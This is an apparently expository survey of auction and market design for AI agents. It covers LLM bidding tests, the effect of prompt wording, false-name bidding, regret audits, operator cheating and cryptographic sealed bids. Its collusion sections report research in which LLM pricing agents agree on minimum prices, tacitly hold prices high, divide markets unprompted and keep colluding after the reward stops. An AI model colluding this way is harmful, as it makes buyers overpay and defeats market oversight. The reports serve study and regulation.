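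*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with published experiments on people. In second-price auctions, most human errors are bids above value, while 81% of GPT-4o's errors were bids below it. Human results are therefore a poor guide to the size or direction of a model's errors, but a better guide to which auction format produces larger errors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do. GPT-4o also reacted to closing rules much as eBay users did. It placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period when the auction ended at a fixed time, and 7% when late bids extended it.

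A stronger model can fail in other ways. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in sealed auctions where each bidder knew its own value. In the clock auctions, it stated the best strategy instead of answering at each price, and it did not complete any runs. An operator should count such runs as failures, since a real user would have lost the item. GPT-5-mini also did worse when the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder had only a rough estimate. The winner then tends to be a bidder whose estimate is too high. GPT-5-mini deviated from the theoretical benchmark by 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules.

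The researchers found no meaningful learning when they let models see the results of earlier sealed auctions, so an operator can't assume that language models will reach low regret just by bidding often. An operator that relies on a welfare guarantee for learning agents should measure the agents' regret or have a separate learning program set the bids.

### How much the wording matters

Small changes to the instructions had large effects in the auctions of Zhu, Shah and Parkes. With the standard wording, the four older models' sealed bids differed from their values by $3.20 on average. Explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what it pays, reduced this to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised it to $4.71, although risk attitudes don't affect the best bid here. In deferred acceptance,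 a note that a rejection only sends the application to the next choice reduced ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2%.

The models' written plans were a poor guide to their bids, so an operator should judge agents by what they do. When the researchers asked models to consider the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not measurably improve. After the most direct explanation of the payment rule, the bids did improve, even though none of the 600 plans repeated the explanation's main point.

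Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid an average of 3 cents away from their values with the standard wording. But one accurate rewording, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70. In 145 of its plans, the model correctly derived the formula for a first-price auction but used it in an auction that wasn't first-price. The rewording did not affect GPT-5. A model that passes with one description of the rules can therefore fail with another, and in a real market each user's developer may write a different description.

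### Bargaining and a layer that checks messages

Albayaydh and Zhao also tested negotiation. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second had the reverse values. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the best total.

When the agents negotiated in free text, their deals averaged 75% of the best value with Llama 3.1 8B and 76% with Llama 4 Scout, hardly better than an even split. With a fixed format for offers and replies, every negotiation ended in a deal, and the averages rose to 76% and 84%, respectively.

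The researchers then added software between the agents that checks each message before delivering it. It returns messages that break the rules, for example by using the wrong turn number or changing the deadline. In auctions, it keeps bids hidden until bidding closes. If a message is valid but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, the software delivers it with a note.

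With these checks, average value was 78% for the smaller model and 83% for the larger, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The smaller model's results varied much less, with the standard deviation falling from 15 to 8 percentage points. The larger model's fell only from 7 to 6, which could also be due to chance. The layer is useful for catching malformed or premature messages, but it can't detect a false bid because it has no access to the agent's valuation.

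The testing software made mistakes too. An early version recorded deals in only 70% of the smaller model's free-text negotiations, and a corrected version recorded them in 90%. When the researchers read the three remaining failures, they found that two were deals the software had missed. In the auction, the software at first read the wrong number in Llama 4 Scout's answers as the bid. Operators should read a sample of transcripts, especially those of apparent failures, before attributing failures to an agent.

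In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, each knowing only its own costs, and agree on exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They succeeded in only one of 24 trials (4.2%), and that assignment achieved only 52% of the possible efficiency. The researchers had planned to compare free and structured negotiation, but a programming error gave the agents the same instructions in both conditions. They also kept no transcripts, so the result does not show whether the models, the task or the software was at fault.

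### How many trials are enough

If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 10% and n = 30, this is about 4%. Thirty trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 10% at the 95% confidence level, but not rates much lower. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass such a test 74% of the time.

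To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to

p = 3/n.

Bounding the failure rate at 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 475 trials in all. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since an agent that bids in 1,000 auctions a day would bid badly in about ten of them.

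Small tests can detect large differences, and thirty trials per model leave no real doubt that the two Llama models differed in honesty. But Llama 4 Scout got its perfect score in trials that all gave the bidder the same value, so the score shows little about how the model would bid with other values.

Repeated answers reduce the real sample size in a similar way. About 40% of the sealed-bid plans that Zhu, Shah and Parkes collected were exact copies of another plan that the same model wrote for the same value and instructions. If 300 trials contain only 180 different cases, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Drawing new valuations for each trial helps avoid repeats.

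An operator that tries many wordings must also allow for chance. Of twenty useless rewordings, one on average will pass a test at the 5% level. After correcting for all twenty of their changes, Zhu, Shah and Parkes found that the two most helpful explanations narrowly missed significance at that level. The operator should confirm the winning version on new trials.

Large samples are usually affordable. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with over 5,000 GPT-4o bidders for less than $400, or under 8 cents per bidder. At that price, running 300 three-bidder auctions for each combination of three models and four wordings would cost less than $900.

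### What tests miss

Second-price auctions and deferred acceptance appear in many textbooks, so a model may recall the right answer without working it out. Some agents in the matching study named the mechanism and its best strategy even though the instructions mentioned neither. Recall helps an agent when the market follows the textbook rules, but it can mislead the agent when the operator has changed one.

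One way to check whether a model is playing from memory is to disguise the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) did this with tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, by rewriting the rules but keeping the same possible moves and results. Models often recognised the original game behind a light disguise and much less often behind a heavy one. Performance mostly stayed the same, although some models did worse with particular versions. Disguise therefore does not always expose a weakness, and good play in a game that the model recognises may still come from memory. A stronger test changes a rule so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, for example by making the winner of an auction pay the third-highest bid.

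Tests also give each agent its user's valuation. Real agents must work this out themselves, and Project Deal showed that they can get it badly wrong. Results from small test markets may not hold in large ones. The matching study had ten agents per market, and most of the auctions had three bidders.

Test results also go out of date quickly. The versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the June 2026 matching study date from late 2025, and the four main models in the September 2026 auction study are older. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent could change how honestly it bids without any visible sign in the market. Operators should therefore keep their test cases and rerun them whenever a model or its instructions change. They should also keep some cases secret so that developers can't tune their agents to the test.

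## Collusion, false identities and the exploitation of learning bidders

A truthful mechanism guarantees that a participant cannot gain by lying if it acts alone, under one name and in a single auction. AI agents can break all three conditions by bidding together, using several names and adapting to what happened in thousands of earlier auctions.

### Joint bidding

In the earlier auction of two blocks of computer time, VCG serves A and B, who value one block each at 7 and 6, instead of P, who bids 10 for both. A pays 4 and B pays 3. More generally, let A bid a and B bid b, with neither bid above 10, and suppose that together they outbid P. Without A, the others would get 10, because the operator would serve P. With A, they get b. The same reasoning applies to B, so

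A pays 10 − b, and B pays 10 − a.

Each bid lowers the other winner's payment but not the bidder's own. If both bid 10, both pay nothing, and the seller loses the 7 it would have earned.

The agreement is self-enforcing. Once B bids 10, A gets block 1 for nothing whatever it bids, so it has no reason to break its promise, and the same is true of B. Welfare stays at 13 here, but collusion also works for bidders who ought to lose. If the blocks were worth only 2 each to A and B, bids of 10 would still win both for nothing, and welfare would fall from 10 to 4. Such bidders take a risk, because if B bid honestly after all, A would pay 8 for a block worth 2.

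A minimum price limits the seller's loss. With a minimum of 3 per block, A and B pay at least 6 in total, but a block goes unsold if the only bidder for it values it below 3.

An ascending clock auction gives stronger protection. In the version described earlier, P leaves once A and B face a price of 5, and nothing they do can make it leave sooner. Milgrom and Segal proved that in such auctions, no group of bidders who each want one bundle can deviate so that every member benefits, provided they don't pay one another. However, the clock auction sometimes produces less welfare than VCG. If A valued block 1 at 9 and B valued block 2 at 3, VCG would serve both, for a welfare of 12. In the clock auction, B leaves at 3, before P does, and A wins alone, for a welfare of 9. Side payments also remain a problem, because A could pay P, which is going to lose anyway, to leave at the start.

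### False names

One user can bid as both A and B. Suppose X values the two blocks together at 8 and either one alone at nothing. Under its own name, X can beat P only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10. Instead, X registers two agents as separate bidders, and each bids 9 for one block. Together they outbid P by 18 to 10. By the formula above, each pays 10 − 9 = 1, so X gets both blocks for 2 and gains 6. Welfare falls from 10 to 8.

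A rule is false-name-proof if a participant who could use several names can do no better than bid honestly under one. VCG is the only efficient, truthful sealed-bid auction in which losers neither pay nor receive money. A bidder can manipulate VCG by using several names, so no sealed-bid auction with this treatment of losers is both efficient and false-name-proof.

The simplest false-name-proof rule sells everything as one lot to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Extra names can only raise the price their owner pays. With m items, this rule guarantees only 1/m of the best possible welfare. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) cites a proof by Atsushi Iwasaki and colleagues that, under a minor condition, no false-name-proof rule can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1), which is two thirds for two items and about 6% for 30. If bidders can also withdraw some of their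 false-name bids, the limit falls to 1/m, so no rule has a better guarantee than the one-lot rule. An agent created for one auction and deleted afterwards could easily abandon a bid in this way, so an operator should ask for deposits.

Some auctions reward participants for inviting others, which gives participants another reason to create false identities. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (2022) proves that a false-name-proof rule for such auctions cannot guarantee any positive share of the maximum possible welfare unless it runs a deficit or leaves some participants worse off than if they had not taken part.

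Collusion and false names do less harm in markets with more structure. Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom showed that bidders cannot profit from false names under VCG if the items are substitutes for every bidder. Posted prices are safe against both false names and joint bids because no bid affects any price. They therefore keep their guarantee of half the best average welfare.

Verified identity can avoid the loss altogether. If the operator knows that both of X's names belong to one user, it can treat their bids as a single bid of 18 for the pair. X then pays 10 for something worth 8, so the trick fails. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) similarly finds that no efficient rule for buying from several suppliers is false-name-proof when one supplier can secretly own several parts of the job. This does not rule out good rules for a buyer that knows who owns what.

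The operator has to verify the user, because verifying the agent achieves little. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that an agent can be copied at will and enters a market with no reputation to lose. A registration fee is a weak substitute for verifying users. A fee of 7 per extra name would deter X from a single attack that gains 6, but if X could use the name in 1,000 auctions, the fee would come to only 0.007 per auction. Verification requires users to give up some privacy, and it does not stop A and B, who are two separate users, from bidding jointly. They may not need to communicate to do this if the same company's software bids for both.

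### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale price sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in a one-round version of this game undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public list of offers. Anthropic does not report how far prices stayed above cost, so the harm to buyers is unclear.

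High prices can be rational when sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose the product costs 10, and 100 buyers each buy from the cheapest seller at any price up to 14. If n sellers all charge 14, they share a profit of 400 per round. A seller that charges a cent less takes the whole market and earns 399, but it earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost. Let d be the weight that a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Staying at 14 is better if

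(400/n)/(1 − d) ≥ 399,

which means that d must be at least about 1 − 1/n. This is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. An agent that can change its price every minute has almost no reason to discount the next round, so even eight agents could sustain the high price.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, measured the prices that two GPT-4 agents set for similar products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was a computer. With a cost of 1, the equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92.

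Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. Agents earned close to monopoly profits when told to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and set lower prices when told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A regulator would struggle to police such wording because it seems harmless.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When a rival cut its price, agents also tended to lower theirs for several rounds, as in the calculation above. Prices stayed high with GPT-5.2 too, and the researchers found similar behaviour in first-price auctions.

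Differences between agents make collusion harder. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that similar open models priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more language models or pairing them with simpler learning programs also broke up the collusion. Combining a larger and a smaller model did not, because one led and the other followed. Having more agents does not always prevent collusion, however, since Anthropic saw it in groups of up to eight.

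Agents may also divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products did this without being told to and without communicating directly.

Once collusion has started, removing an offender may not end it. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) first rewarded agents for colluding and then stopped the reward. The collusion continued even when the researchers told the agents about the change. When the researchers replaced one agent, its partner kept colluding, and the newcomer joined in if the reward was still in place. Fully wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often did not. A full wipe also erases whatever an agent has learned about its user and the market.

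### Q-learning in first-price and second-price auctions

Bidders can collude tacitly as well, by keeping their bids low. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that each valued an item at 1 and used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates how much each possible bid is worth, in this auction and later ones. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates only the estimate for the bid it made. In each of 1,000 experiments, the bidders competed in a million auctions. They learned to bid close to 1 in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was 0.24.

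The difference comes from what a winner learns. Suppose both bidders bid 0.3 until one tries 0.8 and wins. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.3 whether it bids 0.4 or 0.8, so it has no reason to lower its bid. In a first-price auction, it gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, which makes it easier for the two to settle on a low bid again.

Feedback from the operator can prevent this. Suppose both bidders have moved from 0.3 to 0.4. Each wins half the time and gains 0.30 on average, less than its estimate of 0.35 from when both bid 0.3, so they tend to return to 0.3. If the operator announces the lowest bid that would have won, each program can update the estimates for all its bids. The estimate for 0.3 then falls, because that bid would have lost to 0.4 every time, and bids rise to a competitive level. Google began to give bidders this information when it switched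 an advertising exchange to first-price auctions in 2019. But bidders who collude deliberately could use the same information to check that their partners keep to the agreement.

### How much of this is slow or naive learning

Much of the evidence on tacit collusion comes from studies of Q-learning, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little sign that firms use it widely to set prices. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) adds that the main bidding systems on advertising platforms instead solve the problem of spreading a budget over many auctions. Firms also have reasons to avoid Q-learning. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues argue, as discussed in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), that it learns too slowly to be a credible threat and that rivals could exploit it during training.

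Some high prices may be mistakes, because Q-learning treats the market as stable even though the rival is learning too. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin that attributes apparent collusion to poor exploration. According to the 2025 review, Q-learning sellers that explore enough do not collude, and collusion learned in training breaks down when the programs move to the market. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) concludes that collusion between programs with no memory of past prices must eventually collapse, though this can take an extremely long time. In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020), even Q-learning bidders built on neural networks came close to the bids that theory predicts in both auction formats.

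The objection about speed is now weaker. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) examined firms that choose among policies trained in advance. It tested three kinds of algorithm, including language models, and found that each had an equilibrium with collusive prices over a short horizon when the firms had equal costs. Language models also need no special training for a market, so the results of Fish and colleagues do not depend on slow learning.

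Buyers overpay whether agents set high prices by mistake or because they fear punishment for cutting them, but the remedies differ. Better feedback can correct mistakes, though it may also help agents punish price cuts more precisely.

### Audits based on regret

Under current US legal theory, collusion without communication is generally not illegal. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes an audit that requires neither proof of communication nor access to a seller's code. The audit measures swap regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative for that price. Ordinary regret allows only one replacement for all the prices. A seller whose swap regret approaches zero is responding as well as it can to the market, and Hartline counts this as competitive behaviour.

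If two sellers each have a cost of 10 per sale, charge 14 and serve 50 buyers, each earns 200 per round. Either could have earned 399 by charging a cent less and serving all 100 buyers. Each seller's swap regret is 199 per round, so both fail a test that requires low swap regret.

The audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) works from the seller's own records:

1. The seller records each price, the resulting sales and the probability with which its software chose each possible price.
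2. The auditor estimates what other prices would have earned. If the software chose a price with a probability of 1%, a round with that price counts 100 times.
3. The auditor calculates swap regret for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and uses the lowest result.

With enough data, the test passes sellers whose regret is below a chosen limit and fails those with more than twice that limit, apart from a small chance of error. The number of rounds needed is of the order of

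(kp/(αr))² · log(k/δ),

where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price, α the lowest probability of trying any price, r the limit on regret and δ the chance of error. With ten prices, an α of 1%, a limit of 5% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error, this is about two billion rounds, ignoring constants. A seller that changed its price 1,000 times a minute would need four years. More exploration or a looser limit reduces the number sharply.

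*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) assumes the worst about prices a seller never used, so sellers no longer have to try every price. It also shows that a seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. If the auditor in the example accepted 13.98 as a plausible cost, the seller would appear to earn 1 per round at a price of 14 and the same at 13.99 with twice the sales, so its regret would be zero. The auditor therefore has to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry.

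Auditing ordinary regret would be easier but would miss more. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller manipulates another into charging high prices much of the time, even though both sellers' ordinary regret approaches zero.

Prices can also rise when only one seller passes the stronger test. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) studies a seller with no swap regret whose rival never reacts. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, two competitive sellers would each charge 1.47 and earn about 22.3 per round. If one fixes its price at 1.60, the other's best response is about 1.53. The first then earns 23.6 and the second 27.8. The second seller passes an audit because its price is a best response. The first fails, but an auditor cannot tell whether it planned this outcome or merely set a bad price.

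In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticise recent laws in California and New York for trying to restrict the information that pricing algorithms exchange. They prove that in some games, a learner with no swap regret cannot avoid generating valuable information when it faces a rival that adjusts gradually, even if each side sees only its own payoffs. A ban on all implicit exchange of information would therefore also ban competitive learning, though the theorem gives no reason to allow a private chat channel between sellers.

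### How a seller exploits learning buyers

A seller can exploit a low-regret buyer if it knows how the buyer learns. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied learning methods they call mean-based, which almost always choose the action with the best total payoff so far. Hedge is one of these methods.

In a rescaled version of their example, a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 4 in a quarter, at random. The buyer's agent keeps a separate record of payoffs for each value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1 per round on average, or 1,200 in all. Suppose the seller instead lets the agent either bid 4 or stay out.

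1. In the first 600 rounds, a bid of 4 wins the item for nothing. The agent learns to bid 4 whatever the item is worth.
2. In the last 600 rounds, the agent pays 4. When the item is worth 1, it loses 3 on each purchase, but its earlier gains keep the total for bidding 4 positive until round 800. Only then does it stop.
3. When the item is worth 2, the agent gained 2 on each purchase in the first half and loses 2 on each in the second. Its total reaches zero only at the end, so it never stops.
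4. When the item is worth 4, the agent breaks even and keeps buying.

The seller earns 4 in each of rounds 601 to 800, and 4 in about half of the remaining 400 rounds, for a total of about 1,600. The agent has no regret, because at each value neither always bidding 4 nor always staying out would have earned it more. It would have earned more by taking the free items and then refusing to buy at a loss.

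With more options, the seller can arrange the free and expensive periods so that the agent buys in every round and ends up with almost no gain. This works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several buyers with values from the same distribution.

| Seller's method | Revenue over 1,200 rounds | Buyer's gain |
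|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| First-price auction with a falling minimum, against an agent that never overbids | 1,400 | 800 |
| Free items, then a price of 4 | 1,600 | 600 |
| The full scheme | Nearly 2,400 | Almost 0 |

A user can limit the loss by forbidding the agent to bid above the item's value, but the seller can still exploit the agent with a first-price auction whose minimum price falls from 2 to 1 after 400 rounds. When the item is worth 4, the agent keeps bidding 2 to the end, because the total profit from bidding 1 starts to build 400 rounds late and catches up with the total from bidding 2 only in the last round.

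### Learning methods that resist

Braverman and colleagues also designed a learning method that protects the buyer. An agent using it compares its earnings with what it would have earned by acting as it does when the item is worth less to it. In the example, an agent with value 2 would notice that it would have earned more by stopping at round 800, as it does at value 1. The seller can't earn more from such an agent in the long run than it would by charging the best fixed price.

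In general two-player games with a fixed set of actions, a learner with no swap regret has similar protection. It keeps a separate record for each action it switches to, so old gains cannot offset new losses for long. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent then earns no more on average than it could by committing to one fixed, possibly random, strategy. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that, among no-regret methods, only those without swap regret offer this protection. The standard way to remove swap regret is to run one copy of an ordinary learner for each action. With 100 actions, the guarantee may therefore need on the order of 100 times as many rounds, or about two million where Hedge needed 23,000.

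Auctions of a single item allow simpler methods. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, proved that a seller cannot exploit bidders who use gradient ascent, adjusting their bids in small steps that raise their gain. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, showed that any no-regret method, including Hedge, becomes safe from exploitation if the agent learns what share of its values, from lowest to highest, should go with each bid, rather than learning a bid for each value separately. If all bidders do this, the seller's average revenue cannot stay above that of Myerson's optimal auction, even if the seller changes the format every round. The rules need only ensure that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and that a bid of zero costs nothing, but the agent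 must also know how its user's values are distributed.

Outside single-item auctions, several learners may be exploitable together even if each is safe alone. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) study sellers who use learning software on a platform that knows more than they do. They show that the platform's owner may profit by varying its strategy even if no seller has swap regret. The sellers can prevent this without sharing random numbers, but their software must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that no polynomial-time method can provide both joint protection and low regret in all games, unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised method.

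## Checking the operator and limiting what agents can do

Safeguards against cheating bidders don't stop the operator from cheating. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6, but the operator can invent a bid of 9.99 and charge the winner that amount. The winner can't tell, because it never sees the other bids and a real rival might have bid 9.99.

*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted taking advantage of an elderly customer who had trusted him with high bids by mail. According to *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), the US Department of Justice effectively accused Google in a 2023 antitrust suit of manipulating the advertising auctions it ran. Even if the operator is honest, bidders who suspect cheating may stay away or bid less. If they expect the operator to invent a bid just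 below the highest one, they are in effect bidding in a first-price auction.

### Credible auctions

In 2020 the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li defined when bidders can rely on an auction operator that talks to each of them privately. A deviation from the rules is safe if no bidder can detect it, because what each bidder sees could have resulted from some set of honest bids by the others. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the operator more on average than following the rules.

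The first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid. If the operator invents a bid, it cannot raise that price and may lose the sale.

The ascending auction is credible because the operator doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 12, and one leaves at a price of 6. The operator could pretend that a rival is still bidding and let the price rise to 8. The remaining bidder would still be there with probability 2/3, so the operator would earn 5.33 on average, less than the 6 it would get by ending the auction. If the rival had left at 2, pretending would have raised the operator's average revenue, but the operator could earn the same amount honestly by announcing a minimum price of 6 at the start.

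Akbarpour and Li proved that a single-item auction that maximizes revenue can have any two of three properties, but not all three. For each pair, exactly one such auction has both properties, given a suitable minimum price.

| Auction | Truthful | Credible | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sealed first-price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending | Yes | Yes | No |

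Advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, so they can't use the ascending format. This helps explain why the large exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions.

Operators can still manipulate first-price auctions. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) argues that the format's credibility depends on bidders refusing to pay more than they bid, though they have no reason to refuse. If bidders bid half their value, a bid of 5 reveals a value of 10. The operator can withhold the item and later offer it under another name for 8, and the bidder will accept. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers secret deals between the operator and one bidder. Suppose A values an item at 10 and plans to bid 5, while B has bid 5.50. If the operator shows A the rival bid, A can win with a bid of 6. A gains 4, the operator earns an extra 0.50, and B sees only that it lost to a higher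 bid.

### Sealing bids with cryptography

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the bid inside until the bidder opens it, and the bidder cannot change it after sending it. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, use commitments to design an auction that is truthful, earns the most revenue and needs only two rounds. The operator can still cheat in theory, but only by breaking the cryptography. When all values come from the same distribution, the auction works as follows:

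1. Each bidder sends the operator a commitment to its bid. The operator forwards all the commitments to every bidder.
2. Each bidder opens its commitment by sending the bid and the random number that sealed it. The operator forwards these as well, so everyone can check them.
3. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the minimum price, whichever is higher. Anyone who has not opened a commitment pays a fine to the winner.

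An operator that wants to use a fake bid must now choose it before learning the real ones. Without the fine, it could still profit by deciding later which fake bids to open. Suppose there is one real buyer, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. An honest operator earns 1. A dishonest one can commit to a fake bid of 2, open it if the buyer bids 2, and leave it sealed if the buyer bids 1. The buyer then always pays its full value, and the operator earns 1.50 on average. With a fine of 1 for leaving a bid sealed, the operator earns nothing when the buyer bids 1, so its average falls back to 1.

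The fine needed to deter cheating depends on how common very high values are. For values spread evenly between 0 and 12, a fine equal to the minimum price of 6 is enough, however many bidders there are. A fine equal to the minimum price also works for every distribution with a monotone hazard rate, meaning that among bidders still in an ascending auction, the share about to leave never falls as the price rises. For some distributions with more very high values, the fine has to grow with the number of bidders, and the operator may still gain slightly by cheating. In the extreme case where a value exceeds x with probability 1/x, no fine is enough. The operator can commit to several enormous fake bids and open only those below the real one, so it rarely pays a fine and can earn any multiple of the honest revenue.

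The operator may be the one who owes the fine, so an outside party should also hold a deposit for every commitment to enforce it. Older cryptographic protocols often require most participants to be honest, and an operator can defeat that requirement by registering thousands of fake bidders.

Opening every bid also helps colluding bidders check on one another. Commitments sent through the operator don't prevent the side deal between A and B, because the operator can ask A for a commitment after getting B to open its bid. A public board would prevent this if everyone had to post a commitment before anyone opened one.

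### Choosing cryptography after December 2026

Ferreira and Weinberg give the Pedersen scheme as an example of a suitable commitment. Two public numbers, g and h, belong to a group in which it is hard to find the power x for which gˣ = h. This is the discrete logarithm problem. A bidder seals a bid m with a random number r by sending

c = gᵐhʳ.

For any other bid, some r gives the same c, so c reveals nothing about the bid, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But an operator that knew x could calculate the r for any bid. It could seal a fake bid, wait for the real bid of 10, and open the fake as 9.99.

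On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so a market builder cannot tell whether the Pedersen scheme is affected. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to such standards by the first half of 2027.

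There is also some doubt about the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that work Anthropic published separately makes the company somewhat less confident in two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, over the long run, though the work does not break either in practice. The article also describes advice in which the US National Security Agency treats being able to replace an algorithm as no less important than the algorithm's strength.

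Auctions need shorter-lived security than most uses of cryptography, because a commitment has to hold only until the bidders open it, which may take seconds. Breaking it a year later would not change the result. Signatures on identity documents and payment records have to last much longer, so those should move to post-quantum schemes first. A new market could also avoid relying on discrete logarithms by sealing bids with a hash function, which turns data into a short string that is hard to reverse or to match with other data. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, reports that the researchers based their choice for a post-quantum upgrade on a hash function that Ethereum already uses. The software should let the builder swap the scheme without redesigning the auction. If no scheme seems safe enough, the builder can use an ascending auction, which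 needs no commitments.

### Blockchain fees as a working example

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Every 12 seconds, one of them becomes the block producer and chooses which pending transactions go into the next block. Users bid for the limited space through wallet software and trading bots. The producer is the operator for that block, and nobody has a reason to trust it. It can insert fake transactions, ignore bids and make private deals.

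Ethereum originally used first-price bids. In August 2021 it adopted a rule called EIP-1559, under which the ledger's software sets a base fee from past demand. If a block uses an amount of space U and the target is T, the next base fee is

new fee = old fee × (1 + (U − T)/(8T)).

A block can hold twice the target, so a full block raises the base fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. Ten full blocks in a row, which take two minutes, more than triple the base fee. Users state the most they will pay and may add a tip. The block producer keeps the tip, and the software destroys the base fee.

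Destroying the base fee makes it binding. Suppose the fee is 10 and a user values a transaction at 8. If the producer kept the fee, it could include the transaction and secretly refund 3. The user would pay 7 for something worth 8, and the producer would earn 7 from space that might otherwise stay empty. Because the software destroys the 10, the user and producer would together lose 2 on the same deal.

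In 2021, Tim Roughgarden proved that under this rule a producer who cares only about the current block cannot gain from fake transactions, and that the producer and the users cannot gain as a group by settling outside the ledger. Users also do best by stating their true values, as long as everyone willing to pay the base fee fits into the block. This last guarantee fails when demand jumps. If the base fee is 10 and three users with values of 20, 18 and 15 compete for two places, the highest tips win, and the users are again in a first-price auction.

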